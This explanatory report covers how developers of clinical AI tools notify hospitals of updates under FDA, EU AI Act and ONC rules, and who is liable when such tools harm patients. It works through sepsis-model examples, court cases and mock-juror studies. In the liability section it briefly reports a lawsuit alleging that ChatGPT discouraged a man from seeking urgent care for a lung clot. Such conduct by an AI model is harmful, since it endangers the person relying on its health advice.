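The FDA's guidance on change plans covers what developers should tell users. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the developer should add to the labelling what it changed, how it made the changes and how it will inform users. Healthcare Dive notes that the labelling should also alert users that they may need to install updates themselves. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* says that the agency also wants developers to revise their public documents.

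None of this is compulsory, although the 2022 law authorizing the plans lets the FDA require a notification when a device doesn't function as intended under its plan. That power would cover a failed update, but not an update that works as intended and doubles the number of alerts.

A developer could make a stricter commitment by including in its authorised plan a notice to every hospital before each release. The plan becomes part of the device's description (Ballard Spahr, 2025), so skipping the notice would probably breach the plan. Hospitals could rarely tell from the public summary whether a plan includes this commitment.

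Updating the labelling also does not ensure that users learn of a change, because new electronic instructions may sit on a website for months before anyone at the hospital opens them. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, an official recalled that companies and others who commented on the draft guidance had asked for more detail on labelling.

### The AI Act's instructions and safety notices

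Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply correct and complete instructions. These must describe the system's performance and limits, any changes the developer planned at the first assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. A hospital could learn from the instructions that the developer intends to retrain a model twice a year, but Article 13 doesn't specifically require the developer to notify the hospital on the day of each retraining.

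Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, hospitals. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. This duty does not cover an update that complies with the rules but changes how often a ward gets alerts.

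Under existing device law, a European developer that corrects a dangerous fault must send users a field safety notice that identifies the affected devices, explains the malfunction without understating the risk, and lists what users should do. In the United States, Acclarent's 2023 warning about its TruDi system served a similar purpose.

European hospitals can also notice a change from the software's device identifier. The developer must assign a new one if a modified algorithm alters the original performance, safety or interpretation of data. A hospital that records the identifier with each output can at least work out later when the algorithm changed.

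### Tools inside US health records

US hospitals use many sepsis scores that the FDA has not reviewed. The main transparency rule for these scores, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software. From January 2025, the rule required certified software to offer users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool that the health record company supplied.

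The rule text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) covers a tool's developer, funding, purpose, training data, known risks and performance. Two of the attributes concern updates. One describes how, and how often, the developer updates the tool, and the other describes how often the developer corrects performance after finding a problem with accuracy or fairness. A hospital could learn from these that a model changes about once a year, but not that a particular change has been made.

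The developer had to give release and revision dates for tools based on published research or guidelines, but not for predictive tools, although changes to predictive tools are harder to notice. For predictive tools, it could mark the update schedule as unavailable. It did have to keep the descriptions current, so a hospital could look for changes by comparing this month's description with last month's. The software also had to let selected users add their own attributes, such as a version history.

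Few people may have seen this information, because hospitals could limit access to a small group of users, according to ONC (2024). Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* also quotes the agency as saying that it had not finalised a requirement for the software to indicate when information was missing for another company's tool.

### HTI-5 removes these duties

ONC published HTI-5, the final rule that ends this requirement, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's auditor. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven more, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

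That retreat did not extend to the AI provisions. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three removals: the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to manage the tools' risks, and the duty to keep reviewing both. The $1.55 billion in the title is the expected saving from the whole rule, not just its AI provisions.

ONC gave three main reasons, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026): clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the original proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The EHR Association (2026), which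 represents record-software companies, welcomed several of the final changes but didn't single out the AI provisions.

A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the intended readers were a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance staff, not doctors in the middle of a shift, which is a good answer to the first reason. The lack of demonstrated usefulness is also weak evidence for removing the duty, because the duty had existed for less than two years and nobody seems to have tested whether hospitals that had the information chose or monitored their tools better.

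Relying on the FDA leaves out tools that the FDA doesn't review. The nondiscrimination rule covers hospitals' use of those tools and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. But HTI-5 removes one of the places where hospitals could look this up.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that developers will have more time for what their customers need. A large hospital group may be able to persuade developers to use that time to provide better information about updates, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

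### How hospitals report problems to developers

A developer can't warn other hospitals about a fault that the first hospital keeps to itself. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a hospital's duty depends on what it has found:

- **Ordinary monitoring data:** pass relevant information to the developer.
- **A possible risk, even when staff follow the instructions:** inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
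- **A serious incident:** inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

"Risk" takes its meaning from general EU product law, which defines it as a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A hospital would find this definition hard to apply to drift. If a condition becomes rarer and a larger share of the alerts are false, reasonable people could disagree about whether the system is still acceptable.

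A hospital that depends on the system has a reason to keep looking for a harmless explanation for poor results, because it must suspend use if it concludes that there is a risk. Developers could reduce this problem by setting two limits in the instructions, one at which the hospital must send them its results and a second, for worse results, at which it must stop using the system.

American hospitals have no equivalent duty for tools that device law doesn't cover, though they can report problems to ECRI's network. HTI-1 required certified software to collect clinicians' feedback on guideline-based tools, along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location, but did not require this for predictive tools.

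Some companies have their own arrangements for collecting feedback. Epic (2025) describes using support visits, staff assigned to each customer, and reviews of local settings and performance. Staff record potential problems and respond according to their impact and frequency. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how quickly a report from one hospital leads to a warning for the others. Ranking by frequency could also delay the response to a widespread fault that only one hospital has noticed.

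### What a hospital can put in its contract

Where the law gives no right to notice, a contract can. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and require them again with every model update. Dennstädt and colleagues similarly argue that the AI Act will turn a one-off purchase into a partnership that lasts as long as the product. Five terms deal directly with updates:

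| Term | What to specify | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | How many days, which changes count, and which role at the hospital receives it | An urgent security fix can't wait 30 days |
| Release notes | Version number, what changed, old and new test results, expected effect on alerts, and what staff must do | The developer may treat test results as confidential |
| Right to test | Access to the new version before clinicians see its output | Small hospitals may have nobody to run the test |
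| Right to delay or refuse | How long the developer will support the old version | Refusing a safety fix leaves a known fault in place |
| Rollback | Who can order a return to the old version, and how quickly | The old version may have a security hole |

A contract should treat safety fixes and improvements differently. For a safety fix, the hospital needs a fast explanation and a way to suspend the product if it can't install the fix. For an improvement, it can reasonably insist on time to test.

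The hospital can run this test without waiting for patients' outcomes. Suppose it runs both versions on the records of 2,000 past patients. The new version adds 100 alerts and drops 40, raising the total from 340 to 400. Clinicians can read the 140 records on which the versions disagree in about 12 hours, at five minutes each. They should pay most attention to the 40 lost alerts, since some of those patients may have been seriously ill. The comparison shows the hospital what will change on its own wards, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

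There appears to be no published survey of how many hospital contracts contain these terms or how often hospitals use them. Small hospitals would probably do best by buying through a group that negotiates one set of terms and tests each update once on behalf of all its members.

### One update, from release note to ward

Suppose a developer retrains a sepsis model and the new version gives lower scores for the same level of risk, so that a score of 30 now means what 37 used to. Each hospital has to lower its alert threshold on the day it installs the update. Otherwise, the software won't flag some patients it would have flagged the day before.

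The developer puts "improved model performance" on the first page of the release note and the new scale on the fourth. The note goes to a contact in the hospital's IT department, who receives dozens a month and has to recognise that this one affects patients. The contact forwards it to the AI committee, which meets monthly. The update installs automatically in two weeks, so it may take effect before the committee has discussed it.

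If the committee acts in time, an engineer still has to change the threshold on every ward, including wards that chose their own. The nurses then have to learn the new scale. A night nurse who missed the email may see a score of 32, remember that anything below 37 used to be fine, and decide to wait.

This message passes from the developer to the IT contact, then to the committee, the engineer, the ward manager and finally the nurse. If each of these five handovers works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the nurse gets the message 59% of the time. If each works 95% of the time, the nurse gets it 77% of the time.

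Removing handovers would help more than asking everyone to read more carefully. The software could show the new scale next to the score for the first few weeks, but staff will learn to dismiss such messages if every minor update produces one. It would be better if the developer converted the new scores to the old scale, or if the software stayed on the old version until someone had confirmed the threshold, because neither depends on anyone reading a message.

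### Do people read and act on notices?

No published trial or audit appears to have tracked notices about AI updates from developers to clinicians, or measured how many arrived, how many people read them, and whether anyone changed what they did. The closest evidence is ONC's statement that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes, although these were standing descriptions rather than notices of changes.

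Evidence from other medical products is discouraging. In 2011, GAO reviewed recalls of high-risk devices and found that companies often could not locate every device or user. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) found that some FDA drug warnings changed practice quickly, while many had a delayed effect or none. Telling users about AI updates may be easier because the developer usually knows where its software is running, but harder because updates are more frequent and most don't require staff to do anything.

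A week after an update that changes what staff should do, a hospital could run a basic, inexpensive audit by asking 20 nurses and doctors on different shifts what changed. If only eight know, that is enough, even without a precise estimate, to show a problem that the hospital can fix before the next update.

### What patients learn

Several laws require that patients be told about the use of AI. French clinicians must make sure patients know about certain AI devices, and Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis. California clinics must label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine.

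The AI Act's right to an explanation covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage but not most AI medical devices, so the Act gives patients fewer rights over ordinary diagnostic software. Dennstädt and colleagues nevertheless advise hospitals that they must explain the AI's role to affected people on request.

Elsewhere, the duty is often uncertain. Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, report that, judging by existing case law, US doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that they considered an AI recommendation. The position in the EU is unclear. The UK Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* decision, which didn't concern AI, requires doctors to tell patients about material risks of treatment. These might include a known weakness in the software.

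Duties to disclose a later fault usually depend on harm to a particular patient. In England, the legal duty of candour requires health care providers to tell patients about unexpected incidents in their care that caused significant harm, apologise, and follow up in writing. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to disclose a serious event in writing within seven days. Neither rule mentions AI, but both could apply when a wrong output injures someone. Patients may never learn of a fault that harmed nobody or whose victims have not been identified.

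Even when a government finds problems, patients may not hear about them. Nonalgorithmic describes records from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which private companies help decide whether Medicare will pay for care. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The agency did not announce the demands, and the records became public only through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

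Deciding whom to tell is hardest when a fault has affected a few patients among many and nobody knows which ones. Suppose a faulty update lowers a screening tool's sensitivity from 85% to 75%, and the hospital uses it on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. The tool would miss about ten more cancers than before, though radiologists might catch some of them. Writing to all 10,000 patients to reach those few would frighten many others. The hospital could instead run the corrected version on the stored scans, have a radiologist check those whose result changed, and contact the patients who need another examination.

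To do this, the hospital must know which version read each scan. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept its breast screening logs for only six months could delete them before most of the missed cancers were found.

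## Who is liable when an AI system harms a patient?

An injured patient can claim against the clinician or the hospital for negligence, or against the developer for a defective product. Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI. In experiments and surveys, people blame the clinician more often than the hospital or the developer. EU law will make claims against developers easier, but only for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

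### What the patient must prove

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and caused the injury by doing so. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and Germany share this framework but differ in who applies it. American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. A product liability claim is about the product's safety, so the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

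Suppose a developer updates a hospital's sepsis tool overnight without telling anyone, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. A patient arrives with a fever and low blood pressure. The tool raises no alert, and the doctor takes this as a sign that the patient doesn't have sepsis. Antibiotics start eight hours late, and the patient loses a foot.

| Claim against | What the patient must prove | Argument in this case | Likely defence |
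|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, and this would have prevented the injury | Fever and low blood pressure suggest sepsis, with or without an alert | The signs were ambiguous and the tool had been reliable |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital was careless in choosing, running or monitoring the tool | It let updates install automatically and had dropped its older sepsis checks | Nobody told it about the update |
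| Developer | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury | The update made the tool worse, and the developer gave no warning | No sepsis tool catches every case, and the doctor made the decision |

The claim against the doctor is the simplest, because it needs only the medical record and an expert to say what a careful doctor would have done. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was negligent.

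Poor monitoring would be a weak argument against the hospital if the injury happened soon after the update, because a hospital with ten confirmed sepsis cases a month would need about three months to detect this fall in sensitivity. Automatic installation is a stronger argument, since the hospital could have prevented it.

Many US states require a patient who sues over a defective design to show that a safer design was feasible. This may be fairly easy after a bad update, because the previous version was safer. American device makers can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, but in this case the developer informed neither.

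### Would the old version have raised an alert?

The hardest part of the claim against the developer is proving that the update made a difference to this patient. For example, if the old version flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and the new one flags only 60 of those 80, the new version misses 40 patients, 20 of them because of the update. The chance that a patient among those 40 was missed because of the update is exactly 50%, and American and English courts generally require more than 50%.

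If sensitivity falls from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the chance is

(*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (1 − *s*₁)

If an update reduces the share of patients with a condition whom the tool catches from 85% to 75%, there is a 40% chance that the old version would have caught a patient whom the new one missed. The old version would therefore have missed most of these patients too. If the share falls from 85% to 65%, the chance is 57%. These figures assume that the new version catches no patients whom the old one missed. If it does catch some, the chance is higher, because the share can then fall by the same amount only if the new version misses more of the patients whom the old one caught.

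Running the old version on the patient's stored data would give a much better answer than these averages. This requires the original inputs, the version number and a working copy of the old software, which perhaps only the developer has. The patient must also show that the doctor would have acted on an alert and that earlier antibiotics would have saved the foot.

Courts in France and some American states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, so a patient who lost a 40% chance of keeping a foot could receive roughly 40% of the full damages. English courts have refused to do this in clinical negligence cases.

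### What US courts have decided

The Alabama Supreme Court issued one of the few rulings on screening software in May 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. According to the opinion on Justia, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson visited a heart-screening clinic after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test results to HeartWise, whose software labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal" using screening protocols a doctor had developed. The report labelled his heart ultrasound normal. A nurse practitioner went over the report with him, and 17 days later he died of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before his death.

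His widow, Alicia Sampson, lost her negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because its licence left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court also noted that she had not alleged errors in the software's protocols or in HeartWise's data entry, and that her own experts had not criticised the software's results. It allowed her to pursue a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising, and it revived her negligence claims against the clinic and two doctors because no one had properly asked the lower court to dismiss them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) simplifies the ruling by giving the licence term as the reason the developer escaped liability.

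The court treated HeartWise as responsible for the accuracy of the protocols, which could help the patient in the sepsis example. That patient could allege that the developer's software had become less accurate, a claim Sampson's widow did not make. The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and it did not concern machine learning.

Other cases are at an earlier stage. The two TruDi lawsuits in Texas concern a device that does use machine learning. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lung (The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026)). Winters used ChatGPT without a clinician, so OpenAI can't argue that a doctor made the final decision.

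Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, so the public record may miss many disputes about AI. The two best-known public settlements about clinical software were with governments, and neither compensated an injured patient. Practice Fusion, a health record company, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million after it took money from an opioid maker to design prompts that encouraged prescribing. In 2024 Pieces Technologies settled with the Texas attorney general over claims about the accuracy of its AI-written patient summaries. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose more about its products.

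### Is software a product, and does federal law block claims?

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether it covers software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question. If a court decides that a sepsis tool isn't a product, the patient can still sue the developer for negligence but has to prove that the developer was careless.

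Federal law can also block, or pre-empt, a state-law claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a device bars most state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device cleared through 510(k), because that process mainly compares a device with an earlier one. Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through 510(k), so pre-emption should protect few developers. It is less certain whether pre-emption applies to De Novo devices.

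Even if a device has premarket approval, a patient can bring a claim under state law when the state duty matches a federal requirement. A developer that released an update outside its authorised change plan could therefore lose its protection from state claims. A developer that followed the plan would probably keep that protection, although there appears to be no reported ruling on this.

### How contracts move the cost to hospitals

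A contract between a developer and a hospital doesn't normally stop a patient from suing either of them, but it can determine who pays in the end. Suppose the hospital settles the sepsis case for $2 million, and its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $150,000. The hospital bears at least $1.85 million, even if the update caused all the harm. An indemnity clause in the developer's favour can also require the hospital to cover the developer's costs.

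Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses in a framework it released in October 2026. Clauses that leave every decision to the clinician deserve as much attention, because in the Alabama case such a clause helped the developer defend itself against someone who had never signed the contract.

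### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write them into national law by then. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) reports that Germany's version applies from that date and covers apps and AI systems.

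A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a sepsis alarm is, courts must consider any failure to prevent that harm. A missed case is not necessarily a defect, since the tool missed 20% of cases before the update. A patient would have a stronger argument by comparing the new version's performance with that stated in the instructions.

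Under the old rules, a developer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for several kinds of later change, as long as the change was within the developer's control:

| What went wrong | Who may be liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| The developer's update made the tool unsafe | The developer, even if the original version was safe |
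| The developer did not supply an update needed for safety | The developer, if it was able to supply one |
| The hospital did not install a safety update it had received | Generally not the developer; the patient may have a negligence claim against the hospital |
| Someone substantially modified the tool outside the developer's control and put it back into service | Whoever modified it, which could be a hospital that retrained the model |
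| A supplier's foundation model made the product defective | The clinical developer, and also the supplier if the developer built the model into the product or agreed to its inclusion |

The rule on missing updates might cover drift. A patient could argue that a model had become unsafe as the population changed and that the developer should have retrained it, although a tool isn't defective merely because a better version exists. The preamble discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, so courts will have to decide how far the rule extends.

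ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for personal injury but not for money the agent loses. A clinical developer therefore can't avoid liability by directing injured patients to the maker of the foundation model inside its product. It also can't limit what it owes them by contract. If the doctor also made a mistake, the patient can still recover the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from others.

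### Easier proof, and its limits

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the update. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

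In the sepsis example, the 50% calculation would probably be less of an obstacle for the patient in an EU court than in an American one. If the patient proves that the update was defective and that the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The developer, who is best able to run the old version, would then have to show that the old version would have missed the patient too.

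These advantages could weaken if logs are deleted before a patient sues. Patients usually have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. Developers have a reason to keep evidence for longer, because a court may presume a defect if the developer can't produce any. A hospital that isn't a defendant has less reason to do so.

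Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case, under the preamble, they count as newly placed on the market at the time of the modification. An update that changes a tool's purpose could bring it under the new rules, while routine retraining that the developer had planned and assessed in advance might not. A patient harmed by routine retraining of an older tool could therefore have weaker rights.

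The directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product there as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether standalone software counts. The Law Commission has been reviewing the regime since 2025.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The directive doesn't help with claims against doctors or hospitals for careless use of AI. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission dropped it from its 2025 work programme, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

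National law therefore governs negligence. Chambers explains that French doctors are liable for errors they make in using AI, and that neither a CE mark nor any other approval exempts them or the developer. A doctor can defend a decision by showing that they used the tool appropriately, applied their own judgement and told the patient about it. In 2020, the Paris Court of Appeal held a doctor liable for choosing a robotic method that exposed the patient to unnecessary risk, though the case concerned surgical technique rather than AI.

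The withdrawal has left EU patients with more help in suing developers than in suing hospitals. A patient who sues a developer can now benefit from disclosure and presumptions, while one who sues a hospital for ignoring signs of decline must rely on whatever national law provides. This could move more claims towards developers, which seems right when a bad update caused the harm, but not when the cause was a badly chosen local threshold.

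### How mock jurors treat doctors who disagree with AI

With few real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed:

| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
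|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with its false omission rate given | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

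The sepsis example is most like the condition in which the AI also missed the bleed. Agreeing with the AI did little to protect the radiologist, since half of the participants still sided with the patient. The error rate made more difference, but after an unannounced update the published rate might describe the old version, and a lawyer who quoted it could give the jury the wrong figure.

A later experiment suggests that a doctor's working method also affects how jurors judge liability. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result already available, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before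 and after seeing the AI result. That is close to the 56% found in the earlier experiment when the radiologist did not use AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the added legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. However, it takes time, and there is only weak evidence that reading the scan before seeing the AI result improves accuracy.

These results encourage doctors to order another test whenever AI raises an alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up. Doctors have much less incentive to agree with AI when it finds nothing, and in the sepsis example a missed case is the more dangerous error.

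Tacconelli and colleagues tested treatment advice. Their 2,808 participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whom chemotherapy had harmed. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
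| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Doctors who rejected standard advice received the worst ratings in all three groups. When the advice was unusual, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. This counts against the theory that malpractice law punishes doctors for following unusual AI advice. But all the average ratings were above the midpoint, and the study used only one case. Participants also had to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the main dispute in a real trial.

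Participants did not divide responsibility among a doctor, a hospital and a developer in any of these experiments. A jury that heard about an unannounced update might treat the doctor more leniently, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whom do people blame?

In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) asked 287 people in Romania who should be responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The clinician was named by 77.4%, the developer by 49.5% and the healthcare institution by 28.3%. These percentages don't measure how much of the blame respondents gave each party.

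Almost half of the lawyers (45.7%) named the institution, compared with 20.1% of the dental professionals. Lawyers may be more used to looking for an organisation behind an individual's mistake. Many Romanian dentists also work in small practices, where the clinician and the institution can be the same person. The researchers chose participants through professional networks, and two-thirds came from the Bucharest area, so the results may not represent Romania as a whole.

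Respondents in other surveys also put much of the blame on clinicians. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to the impression that the person using the technology controls it.

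Uncertainty about liability could also slow adoption. In the Romanian survey, 74% of respondents said they would not use AI if legal responsibility was unclear. Some may use it anyway, especially if their employer has already installed the system.

### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they can't control?

The "liability sponge" problem also goes by other names. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

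*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a clinic could leave doctors formally responsible for AI outputs they have no time to examine properly. The clinic buys an accurate decision support tool, for example for sepsis, and reduces the doctors' job to checking its outputs. Because checking takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic then gives each doctor so many patients that proper checking is no longer possible. The clinic designed this workflow, so a court that looks only at the doctor's decision may miss the main cause of the harm.

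The argument for holding doctors liable is that their judgement is still the patient's last protection. The doctor in the sepsis example could see the fever and low blood pressure, while the developer never met the patient. If the law excused any doctor who followed the software, doctors would have less reason to examine patients carefully. Giorgetti and colleagues also defend human oversight, and object only to giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it.

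It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for ignoring signs that a competent colleague would have recognised without the software, but not for failing to notice that the software's sensitivity had fallen by 20 percentage points, because nobody can detect that from one patient. A court can distinguish between these mistakes by asking what a careful doctor would have done if the hospital had never installed the tool. This test becomes less useful as doctors lose practice at working without AI, or where the hospital has removed the older checks.

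### Proposals for dividing liability

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use the product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an earlier AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from the laws it proposes, but its point about compulsory tools is strong. However, such laws could leave a patient with nobody to sue, for example in a state where software isn't legally a product and the contract protects the developer. They should therefore protect physicians only where the patient has a workable claim against someone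 else.

When several defendants share liability, a court can divide responsibility by percentage, or let the patient collect everything from one defendant and leave the defendants to settle the balance among themselves. Collecting from one defendant is safer for the patient, especially if a small developer has gone bankrupt. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said Utah was considering shared liability, and saw Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept part of the risk.

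Under **enterprise liability**, the hospital pays for all negligent care on its premises, then recovers money from the developer where it can. England already works largely this way, since NHS trusts pay for their staff's negligence through a state-run scheme. In France, public hospitals usually pay instead of the individual doctor, and they can be liable without fault for defective equipment. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this no-fault rule in 2011, in a case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery. If French courts extend the rule to software, a patient harmed by a bad update wouldn't need to identify the developer. Enterprise liability is simple for patients and gives hospitals a reason to negotiate better contracts with developers, but small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get them.

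A no-fault fund pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. France's ONIAM compensates some serious medical accidents this way, subject to strict thresholds. The US has run a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. An AI fund could charge developers in a similar way. If a tool monitored a million patients a year and seriously harmed 20 of them, an average payment of $500,000 would cost $10 per monitored patient before administration. Injured patients would still have to show that the AI caused the injury, which is often the hardest part. A fund also weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm unless those with worse records pay more.

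**Compulsory insurance.** The AMA wants developers to carry adequate cover. This ensures money is available, but responsibility must still be determined separately. Insurers could improve safety by charging less for products with good monitoring, although they have few past claims on which to base prices. A policy should also cover later versions of the product, since an insurer might otherwise refuse to pay after an update it had not assessed.

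**Liability that follows control over the change.** The AMA argues for placing responsibility on whoever can best understand and reduce a risk. For changes after deployment, this would give roughly the following starting points:

| Cause of the harm | Who should pay first |
|---|---|
| A developer's update, announced or not | The developer |
| A supplier's change to a foundation model | The clinical developer, which can then claim against the supplier |
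| A hospital's new alert threshold or faulty data connection | The hospital |
| Drift that monitoring should have detected | Whoever had agreed to monitor for it |
| Clear signs of illness that the clinician ignored | The clinician or their employer |

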